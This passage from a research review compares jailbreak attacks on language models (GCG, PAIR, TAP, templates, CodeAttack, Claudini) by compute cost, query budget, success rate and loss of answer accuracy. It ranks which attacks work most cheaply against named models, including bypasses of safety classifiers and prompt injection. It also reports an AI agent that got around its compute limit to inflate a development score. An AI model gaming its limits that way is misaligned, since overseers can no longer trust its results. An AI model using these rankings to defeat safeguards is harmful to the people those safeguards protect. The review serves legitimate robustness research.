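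The penalty may be modest. When Chouldechova and colleagues had a separate scorer choose one response from each pool and let the judge grade only that one, the success rate fell only a little. But the scorer was trained the same way as the judge, on different data of the same kind, so the two probably share some mistakes. An attacker can easily discard refusals, but may not recognize a fluent answer that is wrong.

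Stopping at the first success also doesn't show whether the prompt would work again. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a judge scored ten separate responses to each prompt. The scores did not vary for most prompts, but for nearly one in five they ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A prompt that works one time in ten needs ten calls on average for each further success, so it is much less useful than a reliable one to an attacker who plans to reuse it.

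Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. They propose several other measures, including an attack's token use, running time and stability. To measure stability, they repeat the attack on each request, calculate each request's success rate, and take the standard deviation of those rates. A lower value means a more stable attack.

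This formula doesn't measure repeatability, though. An attack with a 50% chance of success on every request gets a perfect score of zero, even though the outcome of each attempt is unpredictable. The worst possible score goes to an attack that always works on half of the requests and never on the rest, although its results are completely predictable.

### Work done before the count starts

Many optimized attacks start from human work. LAA, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, runs its random search inside a handwritten template. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, LAA's success rate averaged 89% across ten open-weight models, while GCG, which had no template, averaged 28%.

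The template may explain much of random search's advantage over gradients. Running the template without any search, and running GCG inside the template, would help separate the two effects. A human starting point isn't enough by itself, since AutoDAN also starts from handwritten jailbreaks and averaged only 22%.

LLM-driven attacks also contain human work, since people write the instructions that tell the attacker model which tricks to try. Xu and colleagues conclude that most attacks still rely heavily on strategies devised by people. A comparison that credits all of this human work to the program favors optimized attacks.

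A warm start hides earlier computation in the same way. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 target calls to find a suffix for one request, then starts the searches for 99 other requests from that suffix, and each of those takes 100 calls. A paper that counts only the later searches would report 100 calls per request, but the average over all 100 requests is 199.

In the extreme case, the attacker does no further searching. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took GCG suffixes from an existing dataset. They also did a single run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an optimized attack on the classifiers that screen a model's conversations, and reused the 135 prefixes it produced. That is reasonable in a study of how well jailbroken models answer questions. But in a comparison at equal budgets, these strings would appear to use as little of the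 budget as templates, because the search was already over.

Published templates also come from a search that goes unreported, since people try many ideas and publish the ones that work. This selection hides the effort spent on the failures and can exaggerate how well the published templates work. Suppose someone tests 50 templates on 20 requests each, and every template has a true success rate of 10%. There is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds on five or more requests, an apparent rate of 25% or higher. Testing the best one on new requests removes this exaggeration, but it still leaves out the effort spent on the other 49.

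### Old attacks and incomplete copies

Publication eventually makes a template less effective, because developers see it too. *AI Security Leaderboard* expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, since providers patch the ones that circulate widely. It took most of its building blocks from papers, code repositories and online communities, and usually rewrote them. A researcher who copies old templates word for word may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with an hour of editing.

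Optimized attacks can also become less effective on newer models. Fang and colleagues ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o but 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1. Six attacks failed completely on GPT-5.1, including TAP, from 2023. Two variants of a more recent attack, JAIL-CON, still succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests. Whatever the cause, a comparison on a recent model favors a new attack over an old one.

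The choice of attacks included in each family can also decide which family appears stronger. On GPT-5.1, methods that sample several prompts averaged 50.9%, and methods that learn from the target's responses averaged 26.8%. The sampling group has only five methods, two of which are the JAIL-CON variants. The other three average about 23.5%, so excluding the JAIL-CON variants reverses the order.

A new attack's developers know how to get the best out of it, but they may have to rebuild rival attacks from incomplete descriptions. To measure how much this can matter, Fang and colleagues had AI agents build each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once with the original authors' code to consult. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. EquaCode, which is close to a simple template, gained 5.3 percentage points, while GTA, a complicated multi-turn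 attack that learns from responses, gained 48.6.

Fang and colleagues picked the five to include recent attacks, attacks whose rebuilt versions had most exceeded their published success rates, and one older attack. Because this was not a random sample, 20 points may not be a typical loss. Still, the pattern suggests that poor reimplementation hurts complicated attacks most. A study that uses rough reimplementations of every attack will therefore tend to favor templates, while a paper that introduces a new optimized attack may have the opposite bias if its authors tuned only their own method.

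### Requests that need no attack

Some test sets contain requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. One "harmful" request in Chu and colleagues' set asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy and judged that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

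Requests that the model answers without any attack make attacks look more alike. Suppose these make up 30% of a test set, and on the remaining 70% a template succeeds 40% of the time and a search 80% of the time. Their overall scores are 58% and 86%, so a twofold difference shrinks to about 1.5-fold. The template also appears to need 1.7 calls per success, when it needs 2.5 on the requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Easy requests therefore favor the weaker attack, which uses fewer resources. Sending every request unchanged before the test would identify most of these easy requests.

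### Is the answer any use?

A jailbroken model can comply and still give a bad answer. This is hard to check on dangerous topics because the judge needs expert knowledge and nobody knows how well the model would have answered without its safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked the answers.

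They produced the refusals by instructing the model not to answer, by fine-tuning it to refuse, and by rewording arithmetic problems to be about subjects like bombs instead of apples. Rewording alone might make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about harmless but unusual subjects, such as unicorns. They kept a problem only if the model could solve its harmless version.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses, counting only questions that it actually answers:

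```
jailbreak tax = (original accuracy - jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy
```

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though not every attack on every model. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, PAIR reduced accuracy on grade-school math by 91%, while many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack's success rate had no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy.

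The tax can be included in the cost per success. If an attack spends b per request on average, then:

```
cost per correct answer = b / (share answered × accuracy of the answers)
```

The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 93.9% of the math problems. A relative drop of 91% lowers this accuracy to about 8.5%, so an attacker would need nearly 12 answers on average to get a correct one, and might not know which one it was.

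Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic argue that this penalty shrinks as models improve. They tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen jailbreaks used ciphers, and most came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. On average, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 33.1% on Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and by 7.7% on Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. By the formula above, those losses raise the cost per correct answer by about 49% and 8%.

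These findings seem to conflict with those of Nikolić and colleagues, who found that larger Llama models had about as high a tax as smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain much of the difference. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study needed a language model to construct, so it didn't test PAIR or TAP, which had some of the highest taxes in the earlier one. A stronger model can decode a cipher that defeats a weaker one, and Zhu and colleagues found that successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. But if an attacker model drops a necessary number while rewriting a problem, no target model can recover it. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model to preserve the question, so lost details may not explain the whole tax.

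The low figure for Opus 4.6 also has limits. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak on each question set and reported the best. An attacker would have to pay for that tuning and would need questions with known answers to do it. Most of the jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the study measures what an attacker would get after a successful bypass, not how often one succeeds. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%, which would raise the cost of equivalent output by about two-thirds.

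The tax doesn't split neatly between handcrafted and optimized attacks. GCG suffixes had almost no effect on accuracy in any of the Claude models, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Like many-shot jailbreaking, both add text around the question without changing its wording. Handwritten ciphers and LLM-driven rewriting change the question itself, so a judge that accepts any compliant answer is most likely to overrate those two.

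## Do gradient-based attacks earn back their compute?

Most of GCG's compute goes into scoring candidate suffixes. With 512 candidates per step, the gradient accounts for 0.6% of the search compute. The scoring is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change.

A full run on a 7-billion-parameter model uses 360,000 TFLOPs, enough for about 31,000 tries with a template, including the judge. The run takes an hour on a graphics card that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second, the speed assumed in the estimates below.

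The compute needed to test each candidate suffix grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. A typical jailbreak request with its suffix is about 100 tokens long. If the suffix sits at the end of a 5,000-token email thread, each candidate takes about 50 times as much compute, unless the program stores and reuses the model's results for the text before the suffix.

### Ten steps on ten models

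Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates on two sets of harmful requests, repeating each run with ten random seeds. They attacked nine open-weight models directly and used a tenth model to test suffixes developed on another model. Each attack had at most ten steps per request. The table covers seven of the models on the larger set of requests. It shows the average TFLOPs per request needed to reach a 50% success rate, with the success rate after ten steps in parentheses.

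| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, fine-tuned on example responses | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
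| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

The templates reached a 50% success rate with the least compute on all nine models and both sets of requests. PAIR sometimes succeeded on more requests than the templates by the tenth step, but GCG tied for the highest success rate only on the two weakest models and never had the highest rate alone.

The extra safety training on Qwen3-4B made PAIR less successful but nearly doubled GCG's success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings unlike anything in that training. A developer who tests only with readable prompts could miss such an increase. Even on this model, though, GCG needed almost eight times as much compute as the templates.

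GCG used 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one, while the templates used only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. But most of the difference comes from how they count compute. With the text lengths assumed earlier, a GCG step takes about 21 TFLOPs on the small model and 195 on the large one. The published totals therefore correspond to about one GCG step per request on the small model and two on the large one, and the templates also went from about one try to two.

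The larger model thus took about twice as many attempts under both attacks. The templates' total compute rose less because most of it goes to the judge, which is the same size for every target. Without the judge, compute rises roughly 30-fold for both attacks. Some evidence still suggests that size helps more against GCG, since GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' rate fell only to 94%.

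### Did GCG get a fair chance?

Ten steps of 128 candidates each make 1,280 candidates, half a percent of the usual 256,000. GCG starts from a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens and changes one per step, so at least half of the placeholders remain after ten steps. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, GCG reached 50% after changing at most four tokens. Many of those requests probably needed little or no attack, so the compute used to search for a suffix contributed almost nothing.

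The comparison also favors PAIR because the judge reads the rewritten prompt, not the original request. In one published example, PAIR started with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught, and by the tenth step had turned it into a question about downloading open-source software. The model answered, and the judge recorded a success. PAIR's 97% may therefore include answers that would be useless to the attacker.

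A longer run would probably raise GCG's success rate. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attacks succeed steadily more often as they use more compute, even against models trained to resist them. But even if a full run succeeded on every request to the 7-billion-parameter model, each success would take up to 360,000 TFLOPs, compared with at most 46 for the templates when they reach a 50% success rate. GCG could therefore be worth running only on requests where the lower-compute attacks had already failed.

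*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026), a small study, did run the full 500 steps. It tested AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, on 18 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. AttnGCG succeeded on one request and took 6 hours and 26 minutes for all 18. GPTFuzzer, which has a language model alter jailbreak templates written by people, succeeded on 15 of the 18 in 3 hours and 9 minutes, plus $0.47 in fees for the language model. At $1 per GPU-hour, AttnGCG's one success cost $6.43, while GPTFuzzer's successes cost $0.24 each, including the fees.

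The judge saw only one AttnGCG response per request, though, while GPTFuzzer collected 500 per request and needed only one to succeed. Much of GPTFuzzer's success may also come from its 25 starting templates, which Martignago and colleagues suspect worked on this model with little alteration. They also tested PAPILLON, a similar method that starts without templates. It succeeded on only four requests and cost $2.70 in fees.

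### Success as a function of compute

Testing at a single limit can't show whether an attack is slow or has stopped improving. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a curve to each attack's success score as its FLOPs increased. They used a saturating exponential, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. In its simplest form:

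```
success = ceiling × (1 - e^(-compute / scale))
```

The ceiling is the success rate that the attack approaches with unlimited compute. The scale is the amount of compute at which the attack reaches 63% of its ceiling.

Suppose a prompting attack has a ceiling of 60% and a scale of 10 TFLOPs, and a gradient-based attack has a ceiling of 90% and a scale of 100 TFLOPs. With 10 TFLOPs per request, the prompting attack succeeds on 38% of requests and the gradient-based attack on 9%. Their success rates are equal at about 110 TFLOPs, and at 300 TFLOPs they are 60% and 86%. The prompting attack is therefore far more efficient at small compute budgets, but an attacker with 300 TFLOPs per request would succeed more often with the gradient-based attack.

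Wang and colleagues compared gradient-style optimization, prompts that a model repeatedly refines, selection from many samples, and genetic search, across several model families and sizes. The prompting methods tended to be the most compute-efficient. They also had high success rates with natural-looking prompts, which are harder to filter out. Success also depended heavily on the topic, with misinformation usually easier to obtain than other harmful content.

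To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues treated each rewrite of a prompt as an optimization step and compared rewrites with GCG steps from the same starting point. The rewrites made more progress. A GCG step uses more compute than a rewrite, as the FLOP formulas show, and it also achieves less.

GCG may fail partly because it optimizes only for an agreeable opening phrase, and the rest of the reply can still be evasive. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *ECHO* that this often happened on Llama 3.1 8B, where GCG succeeded on only 30% of requests.

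ECHO, the paper's own attack, uses no gradients. It changes individual words and keeps the changes that make the model's full reply more harmful, as scored by a small model trained for the purpose. It succeeded on 66% of requests with a single final prompt. However, with the paper's settings it could collect up to about 950 responses per request, and training the scorer took almost 30,000 labeled responses. The comparison therefore shows that a better search objective can help, but not that ECHO uses fewer resources than GCG.

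### The case for optimization

Boreiko and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues. They ran five attacks on ten open-weight models, counted the FLOPs of every model involved, and found that searching over tokens worked better than having a language model write the prompts. Without a filter, average success rates were 89% for LAA, 28% for GCG (run at full length here), 13% for PAIR, and 10% for BEAST.

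Boreiko and colleagues then added their filter against unusual pairs of neighboring tokens, and it stopped LAA completely and GCG almost completely. But when they modified both attacks to search only text that would pass the filter, LAA's average success rate recovered to 82% and GCG's to 24%. PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary language, stayed at 13%. The filter therefore did not make the readable attacks the better choice.

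Most of the evidence for optimization here comes from LAA, whose random search doesn't use gradients. On the first 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, LAA succeeded on 90% and used a median of about 34,000 TFLOPs, roughly a tenth of what a full GCG run uses. GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models, but by more than ten percentage points on only three.

The attacks also did not use equal amounts of compute, because each kept its own stopping rule. PAIR used Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters, as both attacker and judge. If Mixtral processed 1,000 tokens for each rewrite and another 1,000 for each verdict, PAIR's maximum of 60 attempts would take about 12,000 TFLOPs, a thirtieth of a full GCG run. It is unknown how well PAIR would have done with as much compute as GCG.

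Access to the weights can also help an attacker without a search for a suffix. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) introduces an attack that intervenes inside the model while it is running. The paper counts each internal run of the model as a full pass, even when several are batched, because batching saves time but not computation. On Llama 2 7B with six different defenses, the attack needed about as many FLOPs per success as attacks that only change the prompt, or fewer. However, it works only on a model that the attacker runs, and it produces no prompt that someone could send to a closed service.

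### Better algorithms from AI agents

A comparison that uses the standard version of GCG, from 2023, may underestimate gradient-based attacks. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of 33 published attack algorithms and a program for testing new ones at a fixed number of FLOPs. The agents repeatedly wrote an algorithm, read its results and tried to improve it. They mostly combined ideas from existing algorithms and adjusted the settings.

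The first test was against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attacker tried to make it label harmful requests as safe. With 300,000 TFLOPs per attack, the best existing algorithm succeeded on 48% of 40 new requests, and the agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80%. The researchers chose the agents' algorithm by its score on those same requests, which probably exaggerates its lead somewhat.

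The second test was a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. The agents had developed their algorithms on much smaller models and on the unrelated task of making a model output random tokens. With a million TFLOPs per attack, their best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 82% of them, even after an automated search for better settings.

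The attacks in *Claudini* were inexpensive to develop. The researchers used a $200 subscription for the Claude-based agent and five graphics cards per run. The paper doesn't give the running time, but its test budgets allow an estimate of the compute. In the safeguard experiment, the agent tried about 100 algorithms on one request at 1,000 TFLOPs each. The total of 100,000 TFLOPs is a third of the compute for a single attack in the final test. In the random-token experiment, each algorithm used 100,000 TFLOPs on each of five targets, so 100 algorithms would take 50 million TFLOPs, or about 140 GPU-hours. Both estimates leave out the agent's own computation, which the subscription covers.

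The agent could pay for itself fairly quickly. At $1 per GPU-hour, an attack on the safeguard model costs 83 cents, so raising the success rate from 48% to 80% lowers the cost per success from about $1.75 to $1.04. Saving 71 cents per success, an attacker who had spent $200 on the agent would recover it after about 280 successes. A cheaper agent might do as well. Kimi K2.6, which ran on a $20 subscription, independently arrived at the same basic algorithm as Claude and also succeeded on every test case against the 70-billion-parameter model.

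These results depend on earlier human research. In a separate test, the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access instead of the full library, and its best algorithm had about 18 times the error. One agent found ways around the compute limit, such as starting each search from the best suffix of an earlier run. This improved its score during development but not its results on new requests.

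*Claudini* shows that gradient-based attacks can improve a lot with the same compute. But it compares them only with other optimizers, so it doesn't show whether a template or PAIR could have achieved the same results with less compute. In the prompt injection examples, a short handwritten instruction comes before the optimized suffix, and the results don't include a success rate for that instruction alone.

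Both tests also suit this kind of attack because the attacker wanted a fixed output, a "safe" label in one and a single word in the other. A program can calculate exactly how likely a model is to produce a fixed output, but not how likely it is to give a detailed, correct answer to a forbidden question.

### Searching on a smaller model

Running GCG on a surrogate removes the need for the target's weights, and it saves compute if the surrogate is smaller than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed suffixes on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and used them against Qwen3-8B. Ten search steps take about 131 TFLOPs on the small model, compared with about 2,100 on the large one, a 16-fold saving.

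The suffixes worked on 15% of requests in one test set and 6% in the other. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then leveled off, so more steps of the same search would probably have added little. At the 15% rate, the search used about 870 TFLOPs per success, still far more than the templates, which needed at most 42 TFLOPs per success to reach 50% on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The compute saving is also uncertain, because the paper's description of the experiment names a different source model with 8 billion parameters, and searching on a model that large would save nothing.

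Transfer can work better than this. Boreiko and colleagues took attacks developed on Llama 2 7B and tried them on six larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Success rates were high on most of them and lowest on Llama 3.1 405B. Scoring each candidate on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about one-sixtieth of the compute needed on Llama 3.1 405B. However, LAA's suffixes were transferred together with its handwritten template, so the template may explain some of its results.

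Gradient-based attacks are attractive against a closed service because the attacker can do the compute-heavy optimization in private, without risking an account. That advantage disappears if most suffixes fail on the target. At a 15% success rate and one call per request, an attacker needs about seven target calls for each success, while the templates averaged about two tries per request to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

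Reusing one suffix on many requests would spread out the compute spent on the search, but a full GCG run would have to serve about 31,000 requests before its compute per request fell to that of one template try. A good suffix may also reduce the number of later attempts needed. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that an adversarial prompt can make success grow much faster with repeated sampling.

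The algorithms in *Claudini* transferred in a different sense. The agents developed them on small models. Reusing them on the 70-billion-parameter model saved the work of inventing new ones, but each attack still needed the compute to calculate that model's gradients.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree even when they test the same attacks on the same model. On Llama 3.1 8B, Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 10% of requests and PAIR on 4%. Wu and colleagues found 30% for GCG and 53% for PAIR. The two studies used related judges but different requests. Boreiko and colleagues also used a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, to tell every model to be safe. This may have hurt PAIR more, since its prompts are ordinary requests that the model can recognize as harmful.

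The choice of judge and requests can matter just as much. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 97% of requests and GCG on 73%, a 24-point lead for PAIR. Wu and colleagues found a lead of only two points on the same model, with PAIR at 48% and GCG at 46%.

Results for handcrafted attacks also depend on which ones a study includes. Wu and colleagues tested two, FlipAttack and DeepInception. On Gemma 3 12B, FlipAttack succeeded on 65% of requests, DeepInception on 0.2%, and GCG on 0.8%. On Qwen2.5, DeepInception succeeded on 48%, slightly more than GCG, and FlipAttack on 35%. An attacker can try several templates with much less compute than one GCG run, but a researcher who tests only one could easily pick one that works poorly on that model.

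The largest disagreement, over whether optimization beats prompting at all, depends on how to classify LAA. Boreiko and colleagues count its high success rate as a win for optimization, although LAA combines a search with a human-written template. *Claudini* gives some idea of what the search contributes. It tested LAA without the template and ready-made starting suffix on forcing models to output random tokens. With equal compute, LAA did far worse than GCG, as did the three other gradient-free methods.

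Gradients were clearly worth the compute for forcing a model to output random tokens, a task on which LAA ran without its template. With the template restored, LAA was much better than GCG at actual jailbreaks. This suggests that LAA's strength comes mostly from the template, although forcing random tokens differs from getting a model to answer a harmful request.

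## Which attacks win when each gets the same number of queries?

He et al. allowed each of 11 black-box attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per request. They tested the attacks with 200 requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, on five target models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. Three of the attacks are sets of handcrafted templates, which run out after five or eight calls. Seven use an attacker model, and BoN uses neither templates nor an attacker model.

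The table gives averages over the five models.

| Attack | Kind | Success rate | Target calls per request | Target calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | LLM-driven | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 90.7% | at most 8 | at most 9 |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 88.5% | at most 5 | at most 6 |
| BoN | Repeated sampling | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| TAP | LLM-driven | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
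| Rainbow Teaming | LLM-driven | 65.9% | 48.8 | 74 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | LLM-driven | 61.7% | 51.2 | 83 |
| PAIR | LLM-driven | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| GPTFuzzer | LLM-driven | 43.7% | 62.4 | 143 |
| AutoDAN | LLM-driven | 27.7% | 80.4 | 290 |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 24.1% | at most 8 | at most 33 |

CodeAttack's eight templates, which anyone can copy from a 2024 paper, beat every automated attack except ReNeLLM. But the choice of templates matters a great deal, since DeepInception also has eight and came last.

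Even DeepInception uses fewer calls per success than TAP, largely because it stops after eight calls, while TAP uses all 100 on every request where it fails. TAP would need far fewer calls per success if it also stopped early. On a second test set, it succeeded on 36% of requests within five calls, or at most 14 calls per success.

ReNeLLM, the most successful attack in the comparison, has an attacker model reword the request and then places the result in a ready-made scenario. Fang and colleagues classify it as random sampling because it doesn't use the target's responses to improve later prompts. The attack is therefore LLM-driven and partly written by people, but hardly optimized against the target.

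BoN's lead over TAP comes entirely from the two gpt-oss models, where BoN succeeded on 92% and 71% of requests and TAP on 58% and 22.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP was 30 points ahead. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in nearly uniform wording, which gives AutoDAN-Turbo little to learn from, and the same may be true of TAP. Fang et al. also found that the value of feedback depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5% and sampling attacks 45%, but on GPT-5.1 the sampling attacks did better.

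Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one attack is better than another. He and colleagues ran the tests twice, with a different attacker model each time. BoN doesn't use an attacker model, so its results should have been the same, but its average was 81.3% in one set of results and 78.4% in the other. On gpt-oss-20b, its results differed by 6.5 points.

### The order changes with the budget

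On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which attack was stronger depended on the number of calls. TAP led BoN by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but BoN led by 96% to 91.5% after 100.

The final gap is only nine requests out of 200. But the same crossover appears in averages over all five models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests:

| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | BoN | PAIR |
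|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP gains more from its first few calls, while BoN keeps improving because each new variant is another chance to succeed. PAIR ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

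On the same requests, CodeAttack reached a 91.2% success rate within eight calls. TAP, BoN and PAIR had lower rates even with 100 calls, while ReNeLLM's rate within eight calls was about the same as CodeAttack's. Against the smaller Llama on the HarmBench requests, a single CodeAttack template succeeded 62% of the time with one call, and neither PAIR nor BoN reached that rate within ten calls.

### Fewer calls to the target, more to the attacker

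He and colleagues also report how many attacker calls each LLM-driven attack needed to reach a given success rate. The table below gives their results for the smaller Llama on JailbreakBench, with CodeAttack added for comparison. Each entry lists the limit on target calls, then the average number of attacker calls per request.

| Attack | To reach 60% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 and 17.5 | 4 and 30.3 |
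| CodeAttack | at most 8 and 0 | at most 8 and 0 |
| TAP | 8 and 16.6 | 89 and 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 and 7.5 | 82 and 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 and 7.1 | not reached |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 and 17.2 | not reached |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 and 29.6 | not reached |

He et al. compare the LLM-driven attacks with one another and conclude that none uses the fewest calls to both the target model and the attacker model. ReNeLLM uses the fewest target calls, but PAIR and Rainbow Teaming use fewer attacker calls than ReNeLLM.

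CodeAttack needs no attacker calls and no more target calls than any LLM-driven attack except ReNeLLM, so it dominates the other five. At the 90% level, ReNeLLM saves at most seven target calls per request compared with CodeAttack, but it needs 30 attacker calls. ReNeLLM can be cheaper only if a target call costs more than about four attacker calls, which is more plausible when the target is a closed service than when it is a downloaded model.

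ReNeLLM could probably make fewer attacker calls. After each rewrite, a separate model checks whether the prompt still looks harmful, and if it doesn't, the attacker model tries again. The attacker calls counted by He and colleagues don't include these checks, so the true overhead is higher than the table shows.

In another test, with a different attacker model, ReNeLLM needed only 3.8 attacker calls before its first target call, instead of 17.5. The difference must come from the attacker model or the set of requests, because the target, which was also different, hadn't yet received a prompt.

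Neither count includes the human work behind the attacks, an omission that helps CodeAttack most.

### The cheap attacks weaken on newer models

He and colleagues also tested four of the attacks, plus a hybrid of their own, on GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both February 2026). Each attack had up to 20 target calls for each JailbreakBench request. The paper doesn't give the average number of target calls for most of these runs, but the success rates limit what it could be, because every failure uses all 20 calls. The table shows success rates, with the possible range of target calls per success in parentheses.

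| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (8 calls) | 33% (17–24) | 11% (66–73) | 11% (66–73) |
| BoN | 7% (267–286) | 2% (981–1,000) | 12% (148–167) |
| TAP | 50% (21–40) | 12% (148–167) | 43% (28–47) |
| ReNeLLM | 31% (46–65) | 54% (18–37) | 21% (76–95) |
| Hybrid | 85% (8) | 80% (9) | 46% (over 30) |

CodeAttack had succeeded on about 90% of requests to the five earlier models. On GPT-5, it probably still used fewer target calls per success than TAP. It also needed no attacker calls, while TAP made about 90 per success. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP had a higher success rate and used fewer target calls. BoN did badly on all three models, although 20 calls is a small budget for an attack that depends on many attempts.

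Part of the drop could come from a change of judge. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, judged the attacks on the five earlier models. GPT-4o judged those on the newer models, and only the top score on a five-point scale counted as a success. Both judges assessed CodeAttack on the two gpt-oss models, where its success rates were 89% and 82% with Llama Guard and 86% and 76% with GPT-4o, so the change of judge seems to account for only a few points.

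On gpt-oss-20b, TAP scored 60% within 20 calls with GPT-4o as the judge, but 56% within 100 calls with Llama Guard as the judge. A larger budget can't lower the success rate, so the difference must come from the judge, the randomness of the search, or both.

CodeAttack may have been even weaker on Gemini than its 11% success rate suggests. He and colleagues also graded each response from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, and CodeAttack averaged 0.014 over all requests. Its successes therefore averaged at most about 0.13, which assumes every failure scored zero. ReNeLLM averaged 0.514 over all requests, so many of its successes must have been detailed answers.

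The hybrid calls the attacker model once for each call to the target, so its 85% success rate on GPT-5 took an average of 7.2 calls to each model. When He and colleagues removed the attacker model and used only fixed templates, success fell to 5% on GPT-5, 12% on Gemini and 4% on Claude. That version had only five calls per request, but CodeAttack's results also suggest that templates alone no longer work well on these models.

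As with any new attack, some of the hybrid's lead may come from tuning by its own developers.

### How much does the attacker model matter?

All of these LLM-driven attacks used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as the attacker. He and colleagues repeated the tests on the five earlier targets with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the attacker. Average success rates on JailbreakBench changed by up to 10.8 points, and AutoDAN's rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49%. But the second attacker was no larger than the first, so these results give little evidence of what a strong attacker could achieve.

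Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP (an attack based on persuasion) on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts each. They first removed the attackers' safety training, since a model that refuses to help would look like a weak attacker. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

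More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with log-odds, where the log-odds of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 - p)). For the typical target, their fitted line is:

```
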